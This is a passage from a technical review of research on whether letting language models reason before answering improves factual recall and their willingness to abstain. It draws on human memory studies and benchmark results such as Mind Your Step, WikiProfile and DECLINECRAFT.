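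A threshold is useful only if confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith mixed ordinary questions with deceptive ones, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", which many people confidently answer with Sydney. The 30 students' average confidence was similar on both kinds (31% and 32%), but they were right on 28% of the ordinary questions and only 12% of the deceptive ones. The option to skip raised precision to 75% on ordinary questions but only to 21% on deceptive ones, and students needed 50% to break even in the game.

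Difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap. Koriat and Goldsmith also gave students a set of ordinary and very hard questions. Students were right just 11% of the time when they had to answer, but when they could skip questions, 63% of the answers they gave were right.

The model takes the candidate answers as given and doesn't explain how to find better ones. Koriat and Goldsmith cite studies in which paying people to recall more had no effect. Pressing people to guess doesn't help much either. Roediger, Srinivas and Waddill (1989), in *How Much Does Guessing Influence Recall?*, found that large changes in how freely people reported their memories had small effects on the number of correct items, although the effects were larger after a week. The hypermnesia studies show that people sometimes recall new items when given more time, so searching longer and lowering the threshold for reporting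 an answer are separate ways to get more correct answers.

### Changing an answer in an exam

Multiple-choice exams can show the effect of second thoughts without the complication of a threshold for giving an answer. A student who changes an answer has attempted the question both times, so any improvement must come from choosing better.

Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005), in *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy*, studied why people believe in sticking with their first answer. In a later article on the work, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues report that coders found 3,291 changed answers on 1,561 psychology exams. Of these changes, 51% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong and 23% from one wrong answer to another. That is a net gain of about half a mark per exam. Among 160 dental students tracked by exam software, nearly 65% of changes went from wrong to right and just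 over 10% from right to wrong, according to Tufts Now's *What's Best for Multiple Choice Exams?*.

About three in four students believe that changing answers lowers their scores. Wirtz and colleagues attribute this belief to regret. They argue that people feel worse about changing a right answer than about keeping a wrong one, and so remember those mistakes better. To test this, they had people watch a contestant in a mock game show who either always kept a first answer or always switched. Both strategies produced the same number of right answers, but viewers remembered switching as more harmful.

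Students mostly changed answers they had come to doubt, so these results don't mean that they should reconsider everything. *The instinct fallacy* found that both revising an answer and keeping the original led to more right answers than wrong ones, and that students' confidence at the time predicted which would work better. One of the researchers explains in The Conversation's *Should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam?* that students had written down their confidence as they went, so they could consult it when deciding what to change. A student who reconsidered every answer, including those they were sure of, might well do worse.

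### Confidence without accuracy

Some indirect evidence suggests that extra thinking could make people surer of wrong answers. Koriat and Goldsmith describe an experiment by Kelley and Lindsay in which people saw possible answers to general-knowledge questions in advance. The answers then came to mind more easily, and people became more confident in them, whether those answers were right or wrong. In another study, by Chandler, seeing extra pictures similar to the ones they had studied made people more confident but less accurate on a later recognition test.

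Repeatedly thinking of the same wrong name also makes it easier to recall, so a person's confidence in it might rise for the same reason. But neither experiment had people search their memory for longer, and reconsidering can lower confidence too, as it presumably did for the students who changed their answers.

Feeling close to an answer is also an unreliable sign that whatever comes to mind is correct, though it might be a reason to keep searching. Students in Oliver and Humphreys's first session reported 604 tip-of-the-tongue states, and in 292 of them they had a different word in mind from the one the definition described.

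### What to expect from language models

If reasoning helps a model the way extra time helps people, it should raise accuracy even when the model has to answer every question. The gains would probably be modest and shrink as reasoning continues, since people recover fewer new items on each further attempt. If reasoning only lowers the model's threshold for answering, accuracy should rise when the model can abstain but not when it has to answer every question. The answers it adds by abstaining less should also be wrong more often than the ones it was already giving.

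Both effects could occur together, and a longer search may turn up more weak candidate answers. Reliability then depends on whether the model identifies the weak ones and withholds them.

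## Models tested on tasks where thinking makes people worse

Psychologists have found that people do worse at some tasks, such as recognising a face, when they think in words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on six such tasks to see whether the human results predict where reasoning hurts a model. Most were ordinary models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Each of these answered both directly and after being asked to reason first, which compares no reasoning with some reasoning in the same model. The exception was OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that always reasons.

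### The six tasks

**Artificial grammars.** A participant sees 15 strings of letters that follow the same hidden rules, such as FDXDC and DGUMQR, and judges whether a new string follows them too. The rules form a small network, and each valid string is a path through it, with one letter for each step. People can learn to recognise valid strings without being able to state the rules, and in some experiments they do worse when they try to state them. Liu and colleagues built 100 grammars and asked about 44 strings for each. In half of these strings, one letter was changed to break the rules.

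**Faces.** The model is given a picture of a face and must pick out the same person from five candidates. Liu and colleagues made 500 of these problems with an image generator. All the faces in each problem matched on race, gender, age group, eye colour, and hair length, colour and type.

**Rules with exceptions.** The participant sorts ten vehicles into two classes, learns after each guess whether it was right, and repeats the list until every answer is correct or they have gone through it 15 times. One feature, such as whether the vehicle drives on glaciers or in jungles, indicates the right class 80% of the time. Each vehicle also has a unique licence plate, so anyone who remembers the class for each plate makes no mistakes. People who try to explain why the vehicles belong to their classes look for a general rule and learn more slowly.

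**Contradictions.** The participant judges whether two statements can both be true, such as "If A, then it is always the case that B" and "A, but it is not the case that B". People do worse at this if they first explain how both could be true.

The water glass task involves two glasses of different shapes, one of which contains water. Participants estimate how full the other should be for the water in both to reach the rim at the same tilt. People do better when they imagine tilting the glasses than when they reason in words.

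In the apartment task, the participant uses a long list of good and bad points to choose the best of four apartments. In the human study, people who did a distracting task chose better than people who deliberated.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model gained or lost by reasoning. The contradiction row covers the largest of three question sets, and the apartment row averages three levels of difficulty. The open-weight model is Llama 3.1 70B for text and the 76-billion-parameter InternVL2 for images.

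| Task | Problems | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammars | 4,400 | −23 | +2 | −8 | −6 | −9 |
| Faces | 500 | −13 | −3 | −14 | −11 | −2 |
| Contradictions | 1,666 | +41 | +2 | −4 | −5 | +26 |
| Water glasses | 100 | +2 | −4 | −4 | +1 | −8 |
| Apartments | 300 | +1 | +12 | +9 | – | −33 |

None of the differences for water glasses was statistically significant. Llama's large loss on apartments came partly from replies that never reached an answer.

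For the vehicles, Liu and colleagues counted how many passes each model needed through each of 240 lists. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned. Reasoning raised the average from 2.3 to 6.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 2.4 to 5.5 for Claude 3 Opus. When GPT-4o reasoned, it got stuck at about eight correct vehicles out of ten, the score that the general rule gives.

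The paper's most quoted figure is a 36-point drop in accuracy on grammars, from 94% for GPT-4o answering directly to 58% for o1-preview, on 440 strings. These are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. But GPT-4o itself fell from 94% to 63% when it reasoned about a subset of 440 strings, so most of the drop appears within a single model.

### When a human weakness should carry over

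Liu and colleagues argue that reasoning should hurt a model only if the limitation that makes people worse also applies to the model. Three of the tasks meet this condition. Words describe faces and complicated letter patterns poorly for both people and models, and looking for an explanation favours general rules over exceptions. The other three tasks don't meet it. The people in the contradiction study had no training in logic, whereas models' training data contains a great deal of it. People have handled glasses of water and can imagine tilting one, but a model has no such experience for verbal reasoning to displace. People couldn't look back at the apartment descriptions, while the models had every statement in their input and could add up the good and bad points.

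The condition makes sense, but it is easier to apply after seeing the results. It doesn't explain why reasoning made Claude 3 Opus and Gemini worse at spotting contradictions. The apartment result may not need explaining, because the human finding is a version of the distraction effect that Nieuwenstein and colleagues failed to replicate. Liu and colleagues also accept that adapting the tasks for models may have removed whatever makes the tasks hard for people.

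To check whether psychology helps find tasks where reasoning hurts, they compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of direct and reasoned answers. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier set, and none had as large an average loss. This probably overstates the evidence, because the 50 results come from only six tasks and results on the same task tend to be correlated. Still, the losses on grammars, faces and vehicles are large enough to take seriously.

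### How the reasoning goes wrong

In one failed answer, GPT-4o wrote that all 15 example strings had seven letters, although nine were shorter. It then rejected a valid string for having only six letters.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, looked for the cause of such failures using 16 models and nine sets of problems in which the model has to infer a pattern from examples. Direct answers were 5.1 points more accurate on average than answers given after reasoning. One cause is that reasoning puts text between the examples and the answer. Accuracy also generally fell when the models recited Shakespeare's sonnets or counted down before answering, and it improved when the researchers moved the reasoning in front of the examples. The models were also bad at stating the pattern. On one set, they answered 17% of problems correctly but found the right rule and applied it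 correctly in only 5%, so many right answers came with wrong reasoning.

Models that always reason have a similar weakness. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) had models work out the rules of altered games from records of play. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 identified one unusual chess rule 55–65% of the time, while the reasoning models identified it less than 25% of the time. The two groups contain different models, though, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the gap. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested newer models with and without thinking, using simple operations on strings of letters. Thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at a test involving palindromes but hardly affected Gemma4-31B.

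Better instructions can help a lot. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to focus on the licence plate and check whether it had seen that plate before, it learned every list by the second pass, with or without reasoning. On the grammars, however, telling it to look at pairs of neighbouring letters raised its accuracy with reasoning only from 64% to 68%, still far below its accuracy when it answered directly.

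### What the face task measures

The drop in performance on faces looks like verbal overshadowing, but much of the explanation for that effect in people can't apply to models. A witness describes the robber from memory, whereas the model still has the original face in its input when it answers. Describing a face also makes witnesses more cautious about picking anyone, but this is unlikely to have caused the model's errors because the task had no "not present" option.

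Liu and colleagues tried 100 problems in which the candidate faces had different descriptions, and reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 61% to 32%. This was a larger loss than in the original task, where all the candidates match the same basic description. Perhaps the model turns each face into a description and loses the details that don't fit into words, but that should do less harm when the descriptions differ. The model may also have been describing the faces wrongly.

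The model may also have lost track of which image was which. To test this, the researchers showed GPT-4o two faces at a time and asked whether they belonged to the same person. Accuracy fell from 72% to 62%, but the test had only 100 problems, so the drop could be due to chance.

Other studies disagree about how much visual detail models have beyond what they can put into words. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that a model's verbal descriptions of shapes almost fully accounted for how well it matched them, which suggests that it had little other detail to use. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that models match faces and other things much better when they can name them, even when their internal representations contain the detail needed to match the unnamed ones. The evidence from internal representations seems more informative, because a matching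 score can't reveal detail that a model has but doesn't use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at least, could use such detail, since it matched 98% of the faces when it answered directly and 95% when it reasoned.

Models may also rely too heavily on text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested six vision-language models on images and text that disagreed. The models gave more weight to whichever was more reliable, but they adjusted less than an ideal observer would, and many answers copied the text. A model that has misdescribed a face might also trust its description over the picture. That would be more like Meissner's experiment, where students who had written wrong details tended to pick the wrong man, than like the loss of a visual memory. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

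### Reasoning and errors about images

The problem extends beyond faces. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning-trained vision models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models did worse across five tests of perception. One, for example, counted three people in a picture of four. The reasoning models also gave less attention to the image, meaning that they drew on it less when producing each word, and this attention fell further when the researchers made the reasoning longer. This fits the idea that text crowds out the image, but it doesn't prove that the shift in attention causes the errors.

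The accuracy of these models first rose with reasoning length and then fell, and on perception tests it peaked at short or moderate lengths. Leaving the reasoning empty also hurt their performance. The gap between them and the original models may therefore come from the training rather than the text they write. All eight share one family of base models, so other families might behave differently.

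In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had the same models answer with and without a chain of thought, which removed the effect of training. Reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 4.6 points at locating objects, 4.8 at counting them, and 3.3 on picture questions that require outside knowledge. It raised accuracy by 6.1 points in mathematics and 2.9 in science. The knowledge questions are the closest to factual recall, but a model can also get them wrong by misreading the picture. When the researchers hid essential parts of the images in a separate test, reasoning models expressed more doubt but often answered anyway.

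Thinking still makes newer models worse at some visual tasks. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models with thinking off and on. Thinking lowered average accuracy from 29% to 20% on a task about volume and from 56% to 48% on one about the visible floors of a building. The budget was only 1,024 tokens, which may have cut some of the reasoning short. In *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (2026), thinking helped models explain illusions but made Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 worse at detecting or describing them.

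*When Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that longer chains of thought predict visual errors fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.78. This doesn't show that length causes the errors, since a difficult image could lead to both long reasoning and mistakes. The accuracy losses may also be avoidable, since *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) describes a training method that keeps the reasoning tied to the image and reduces them.

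Reasoning can make a model more accurate about details it has been given but less accurate about cause and effect. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 with questions about a described world. Extended thinking cut errors about details that the model could read from the description, from 2.8% to 1.1% for Sonnet and from 3.7% to 1.7% for Opus. On questions where the model had to work out what would happen, errors rose from about 20% to 24% for one model and 25% for the other.

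### From these tasks to factual recall

None of the six tasks in *Mind Your Step* requires the model to recall a stored fact. The strings, faces, vehicles and statements are all in the prompt, and the model has to use them well. The results show that written reasoning can make a model much less accurate, but they don't measure how well it recalls facts from its weights.

The condition that Liu and colleagues propose gives little reason to expect longer reasoning to harm recall. It requires a task where thinking makes people worse, but people usually recall slightly more when they have more time. Liu and colleagues also note that verbal overshadowing doesn't extend to spoken statements, and a name or date is just as easy to put into words. Some causes of the harm in their tasks have no counterpart in factual recall, since a closed-book question has no image to neglect and usually no examples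 for the reasoning to push further from the answer.

The vehicle task is the closest to recall, because each label belongs to a particular plate and following the general rule gives the wrong label for the exceptions. Naming a neural network pioneer as the Rosenblatt award winner would be a similar mistake. But GPT-4o's direct answers did so well because the plates and labels were already in its input. On the first pass, before it had seen any labels for those vehicles, reasoning made it more accurate. A model that can't recall Sugeno directly is in a similar position, and reasoning towards a likely candidate may be the best it can do.

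Reasoning poses a greater risk to facts that the model would have got right without it. The model could rely on a false statement it made while reasoning, as GPT-4o did when it miscounted the letters. To measure how often this happens, researchers have to ask the same model factual questions with reasoning off and on.

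## The same model with reasoning switched off and on

A hybrid model uses the same weights whether it answers directly or reasons first. If it reliably recalls a name only when reasoning is on, the cause can't be a larger model, better training data or new information.

Training may still have favoured one mode over the other, and Gekhman and colleagues used filler text to examine this possibility. Studies comparing the two modes mostly find that reasoning helps recall, but they differ on whether it makes models better or worse at abstaining.

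### A hundred answers to each question

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on 2,000 questions, taking up to 100 answers to each question in each mode. Half the questions came from SimpleQA Verified and half from EntityQuestions, a set built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?". The researchers used only the EntityQuestions items about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels, which are hard to guess because they have many possible answers.

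Their measure was pass@k. If c of the n answers to a question are correct, the estimated chance of at least one correct answer among k is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 100 answers per question, the average pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and the average pass@100 is the share of questions that the model got right at least once.

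Reasoning might help in two ways, and distinguishing them takes many answers to the same question. Suppose a model gets a question right 20% of the time without reasoning and 40% of the time with it. Its pass@1 doubles, but its pass@100 was already almost 100%, so reasoning has only made an answer the model could already give more likely. Suppose the rate on another question rises from 0.1% to 3%. Someone who asks once will hardly notice, but pass@100 rises from about 10% to 95%, so reasoning has brought out an answer that the model almost never gave before.

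Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and the gap often widened as k grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of k. Ordinary accuracy improved too. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 20.6% to about 28% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to about 57% on EntityQuestions, although the scores with reasoning were measured on slightly fewer questions.

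Gekhman and colleagues note that researchers usually find gains in mathematics and code at small k that disappear at large k. But those studies compare a base model with a version trained to reason, so they measure the effect of the training rather than of reasoning itself.

Pass@k ignores wrong answers, so a model that names one right person and 99 wrong ones scores the same as a model that names the right person once and otherwise says "I don't know". It also rewards variety, because a model that guesses a different year each time will eventually guess the right one. The rise in ordinary accuracy suggests that variety isn't the whole explanation.

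The Qwen3-32B result needs extra caution because the sampling settings differed between modes. Following the developer's recommendations, the researchers sampled each token from the most likely options, which together made up 95% of the probability with reasoning on but only 80% with it off. The tighter limit makes unusual answers rarer, although the slightly higher temperature used with reasoning off, which makes sampling more random, partly offsets this. Some of the near-doubling may therefore come from the settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash had identical settings in both modes, so its results are more convincing.

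### Simple questions gain too

One obvious explanation is that reasoning breaks complicated questions into steps. SimpleQA Verified labels the questions that require reasoning or several steps, about a tenth of the total, so Gekhman and colleagues could compare them with the rest. They combined each pair of pass@k curves into one score,

Ω = Σ k·r(k) / Σ k, for k from 1 to 100,

where r(k) is the percentage by which reasoning raises pass@k. The score emphasises large k. Values above 50 carry three quarters of the weight, and pass@1, which matters most to an ordinary user, carries one part in 5,050.

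Reasoning showed no sign of helping more on complex questions than on simple ones. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped for every model, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the interval for complex questions included zero. There were only about 100 complex questions, so the intervals were wide and a real difference could have gone unnoticed. Gekhman and colleagues say that a proper test would need simple and complex versions of the same question. The improvement on simple questions is more persuasive, since those questions have no steps to break down.

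Weaker models had higher Ω scores, which the researchers take as a sign that these models have more knowledge they can't readily use. That may be right, but the score measures relative gains, which gives models with a low starting point an advantage. A rise from 10% to 20% counts as a 100% gain, while a rise from 50% to 60% counts as a 20% gain.

### Stored facts that a model can't produce

Calderon and colleagues examined whether the extra correct answers are stored facts or lucky guesses. They used WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each, to test 13 models with and without reasoning, and collected eight answers to every question. Seven of the models, from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 families, have a trained reasoning mode. The other six, two GPT-4.1 models and four Gemma 3 models, reasoned only when the prompt asked them to.

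The study counts a fact as encoded if the model can complete it in its original passage, and as recallable if the model can also produce it without the passage. Both tests require more than half of the gradable answers to be correct. Reasoning stays off in the encoding tests because a model that reasoned might work out the name from the passage instead of remembering it.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without reasoning, and 11–12% with it. For the strongest models, most failures on this test therefore came from recall, not from missing knowledge. Smaller models had encoded less. The smallest Gemma 3 model had failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the largest had failed to encode 23%.

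The 95–98% figure may be a little high, since a passage of about 100 words can help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing names that a reader could not easily infer. The figure also applies only to Wikipedia, so it is weak evidence about facts from obscure sources.

In the seven models with trained reasoning, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly, and only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. This pattern fits the idea that reasoning helps a model find what it has stored. It doesn't fully exclude inference, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. But the questions are single-hop, and recall is the simpler explanation.

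These recovery rates count only the facts that models gained by reasoning. If a model knows a fact without reasoning, the study classes it as directly recalled, even if the model loses the fact when reasoning is on. Calderon and colleagues mention that models did lose some facts this way and that counting only the gains slightly overstates performance. The lost facts matter as much as the recovered ones in judging whether reasoning makes recall less reliable.

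The researchers also checked whether reasoning just makes answers more varied. More variety might raise a model from zero correct answers out of eight to two, but it is unlikely to raise it to seven. In six of the models with trained reasoning, reasoning increased both the number of questions the model got right at least once and the number it got right almost every time. This makes it less likely that the pass@k gains come only from variety.

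The Gemma 3 models with 4 billion parameters or more, which reasoned only when prompted, instead got more questions right at least once but fewer right consistently. GPT-4.1, also prompted to reason, improved modestly on both measures. Calderon and colleagues suspect that the benefit depends on training a model to reason, though the model families also differ in size and training data. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step may therefore make its factual answers less dependable, even when a reasoning model would benefit.

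### Rare facts and reversed questions

Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. The table shows the share of encoded facts that two models could recall. Popular facts come from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, and rare facts come from the least visited fifth. A reversed question asks for the name that appears first in the source passage, such as which band played its first gig at a particular club. The last column is calculated from the others.

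| | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain in points | Share of missing facts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, popular facts | 84.6% | 95.9% | 11.3 | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, rare facts | 63.3% | 83.4% | 20.1 | 55% |
| GPT-5, direct questions | 82.9% | 95% | 12 | 70% |
| GPT-5, reversed questions | 74% | 93% | 19 | 73% |

Reasoning helps more with rare facts partly because the model fails to recall more of them without it. This narrows the gap in recall between rare and popular facts, but Gemini 3 Pro still recovered a smaller share of the rare facts it couldn't recall directly than of the popular ones.

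Reasoning almost closed the gap between reversed and direct questions. When the models could choose from four options, they did at least about as well on reversed questions as on direct ones. They could recognise the link in both directions but had trouble producing the name when the question was reversed. Similarly, extra time has reliably helped people recall words but not recognise them.

### What WikiProfile can't show about abstention

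Calderon and colleagues grade each question by precision, c/(c+i), where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Abstentions and answers at the wrong level of detail don't count. A model that answered correctly once and declined seven times would get the same perfect grade as one that answered correctly all eight times. The study therefore can't show whether reasoning makes a model more or less willing to say "I don't know".

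Fewer than 5% of responses fell outside the two counted grades. This strengthens the evidence on recall, because models that already answer almost everything can't raise their scores much by guessing more often. Accuracy still rose in the models with trained reasoning, which is consistent with reasoning improving access to memory.

### Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Zhao and colleagues compared six models with reasoning off and on, using 800 questions from SimpleQA and 824 from FRAMES. FRAMES questions often require combining several facts, for example to work out which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

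"On" meant only a little reasoning: low effort for the two GPT-5 models, a budget of 256 tokens for Gemini and 1,024 for Claude, and the natural length for Qwen. "Off" meant minimal effort for the GPT-5 models, which averaged zero reasoning tokens at that setting. Each cell in the table gives the percentage with reasoning off and then on. Each answer rate is the sum of the two columns before it.

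| | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: hallucination ratio | SimpleQA: answer rate | FRAMES: accuracy | FRAMES: hallucination ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 44.6 → 56.3 | 14.6 → 64.9 | 10.4 → 15.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 97.4 → 62.7 | 22.0 → 47.1 | 61.9 → 30.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 41.7 → 70.5 | 16.9 → 32.8 | 25.1 → 25.9 |
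| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 60.5 → 72.2 | 50.4 → 52.8 | 42.0 → 37.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 80.9 → 33.3 | 8.3 → 17.0 | 64.3 → 37.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 52.6 → 36.5 | 8.6 → 18.3 | 37.0 → 34.1 |

Every model became more accurate on FRAMES, as expected for questions with several steps. The SimpleQA results are more relevant to recall, and they vary widely between models.

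GPT-5 got twice as many questions right and fewer wrong, so its precision rose from 45% to 74%. The GPT-5 mini results are especially clear evidence of better recall. The model answered far fewer questions and still got more of them right, which more guessing can't explain.

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered many more questions with reasoning on. Per 100 questions, it gave a net total of about 10 more right answers and 19 more wrong ones. About a third of the net increase was correct, slightly better than its 30% precision with reasoning off. If the model had only lowered its threshold for answering, the added answers should have been less accurate than the earlier ones. It seems to have recalled more facts and also become more willing to answer.

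Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. By these figures, reasoning helps Gemini 2.5 Flash only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. The result also comes from a very tight reasoning budget, which cut some of the reasoning short.

Reasoning didn't improve Qwen3-8B's accuracy, but its share of wrong answers fell from 77% to 30% because it declined most of the questions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two Qwen models didn't have enough information about these facts for reasoning to recover them. That is plausible for small models, but accuracy could also have stayed flat if reasoning recovered a few facts while the model declined other questions it would have answered correctly.

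Claude Sonnet 4's small gain of 2.9 points is hard to interpret. With only 800 questions, it could be due to chance. The prompts also differed, since only the one used with reasoning included an instruction to use all of the thinking tokens. Unlike the other models, Claude and GPT-5 mini were not instructed to decline when unsure.

### Questions that no model should be able to answer

When a model declines a SimpleQA question, a researcher can't easily tell whether it lacked the fact or gave up too soon. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) gets around this with questions about Minecraft, a video game that keeps adding new features. The test has 700 questions about features that the game's wiki covered by 31 March 2025, and 300 about features that had no wiki page until after that date. One of those 300 asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is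 four, but a model trained before the armour existed should say that it doesn't know.

The researchers ran 13 models with thinking off and on. Some tests supplied pages from the wiki, but in the closed-book tests the models had to rely on their own knowledge and were told to decline if they didn't know the answer. On unanswerable questions in the closed-book tests, thinking lowered the rate of correct abstention (admitting not knowing) by an average of 14 points. The drop was statistically significant for eight models, and no model improved significantly. Accuracy on the answerable questions rose by 1.1 points.

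The table shows five of the models, again with thinking off and then on.

| | Correct abstention (unanswerable questions) | Attempted (answerable questions) | Accuracy (answerable questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% → 6.7% | 69.9% → 95.9% | 23.8% → 38.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.0% → 11.4% | 76.6% → 88.5% | 16.3% → 18.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.3% → 15.6% | 83.9% → 86.5% | 17.6% → 16.5% |
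| Qwen3-8B | 23.0% → 22.2% | 92.3% → 85.3% | 17.1% → 12.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% → 6.7% | 95.0% → 93.2% | 33.4% → 34.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash accounts for nearly all of the average gain in accuracy. The other 12 models gained roughly nothing on average. The scoring may hide some improvement, because a model that ran out of its 16,000 tokens before answering scored zero for accuracy. This happened often with the three Qwen3.5 models, at least on the unanswerable questions. Even so, the results provide little evidence that thinking helps every model recall every kind of fact.

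Models often responded that the new item didn't exist, and the drop in correct abstention depends heavily on how these responses are counted. Thakur and colleagues call them premise denials and don't count them as correct abstentions, because a model can't know what the game has added since its training. About 55% of the abstentions lost with thinking on became premise denials, and the rest became attempted answers.

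If denials count as abstentions, the average rate rises by 1.9 points instead of falling by 14, with significant increases for five models and significant decreases for three. The stricter rule seems right for judging reliability, since "there is no copper horse armour" is false and could mislead someone. But the average result doesn't show that thinking makes models invent more armour values.

The prompt also didn't include a warning that the game might contain items newer than the models' training data. A model has less reason to deny that an award from 2010 exists, so the effect might be smaller for ordinary factual questions.

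On the 300 unanswerable questions, thinking turned 65 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's abstentions into answers and 56 into denials that the new items existed, while only six responses changed the other way. In tests by Gekhman and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, the same model recalled more facts with reasoning on, so it is the clearest example of recall getting better while abstention gets worse.

### How recall can improve while abstention gets worse

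The two effects can coexist because they mostly concern different questions. Reasoning may bring up the right answer when a model has stored a fact but can't recall it directly, but it can also bring up plausible names when the model has never stored the fact. If the model can't distinguish these cases, it will answer more often in both. This can happen even if its threshold for answering stays the same, because the model may rate a wrong name as more likely after several sentences about the topic.

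Suppose, for example, that a model has stored the answers to 60 of 100 questions.

| | Stored, reasoning off | Stored, reasoning on | Never stored, reasoning off | Never stored, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Incorrect | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Not attempted | 20 | 5 | 30 | 10 |

Recall improves, with accuracy rising from 30% to 45%. But the hallucination ratio also rises, from 20% to 40%, and correct abstention on facts the model never stored falls from 75% to 25%.

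Whether reasoning raises the total score depends on how many of the facts the model has stored. In this example, reasoning adds one right answer for every four stored facts and one wrong answer for every two facts the model never stored. If s is the share of stored facts and p is the penalty for a wrong answer, reasoning raises the score when s/4 is greater than p(1−s)/2, or when s exceeds 2p/(1+2p). The model must therefore have stored more than two thirds of the facts if the penalty is 1, and more than about 95% if it is 9.

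This helps explain why the studies seem to disagree. The strongest models had encoded nearly all the facts in WikiProfile, so reasoning could help them recover many facts and had few chances to produce names for facts they hadn't stored. The later Minecraft questions are the opposite case, since the models shouldn't have stored any of the answers. SimpleQA probably falls between the two, with the number of stored answers varying by model.

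But GPT-5 mini and both Qwen3 models answered fewer SimpleQA questions with reasoning on, contrary to the example's assumption that reasoning makes a model answer more often. Reasoning can also turn up grounds for doubting an answer, or reveal that the model has no good candidate.

With reasoning on, Qwen3-14B abstained more often on SimpleQA but less often on the unanswerable Minecraft questions. The instructions may partly explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues told the model to answer only when sure, while Thakur and colleagues told it to decline if its knowledge didn't contain the answer, which a model could read as a weaker demand. On the Minecraft questions, the model could also deny that an item existed, and denials replaced over half of the abstentions it lost there.

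## Experiments that replace or edit the reasoning text

With reasoning turned on, a model processes more tokens before it answers and also writes sentences that may help it recall the answer. Gekhman and colleagues separated these effects by keeping the model and the question the same and changing only the reasoning text. They used only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the experiments needed a lot of computing.

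### Replacing the reasoning with filler

A language model puts each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much processing it can do if it has to answer immediately. Each extra token adds another pass through the layers, and later tokens can use what the model computed at earlier ones. Extra text might therefore help even if it is meaningless. Gekhman and colleagues call this the computational buffer effect.

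In one test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning trace with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again.

| Accuracy | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Filler as long as the original trace | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Full reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Filler produced about three quarters of the accuracy gain from full reasoning on SimpleQA Verified and nearly nine tenths on EntityQuestions. These fractions are approximate because the scores for full reasoning cover slightly fewer questions. For someone who asks a question once, most of the benefit seems not to depend on what the model writes. Full reasoning still did better on pass@k, and no length of filler fully closed the gap.

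Some of the gain from filler could come from reasoning mode itself, since training may have favoured answering in that mode. Gekhman and colleagues also tried a trace with a single "Let me think.", which kept the mode the same but removed nearly all the extra tokens. The full-length filler consistently did better, so the mode can't explain the whole effect. The control isn't perfect, because a three-word trace must be unusual for a model trained to write long ones, while the full-length filler at least has a normal length.

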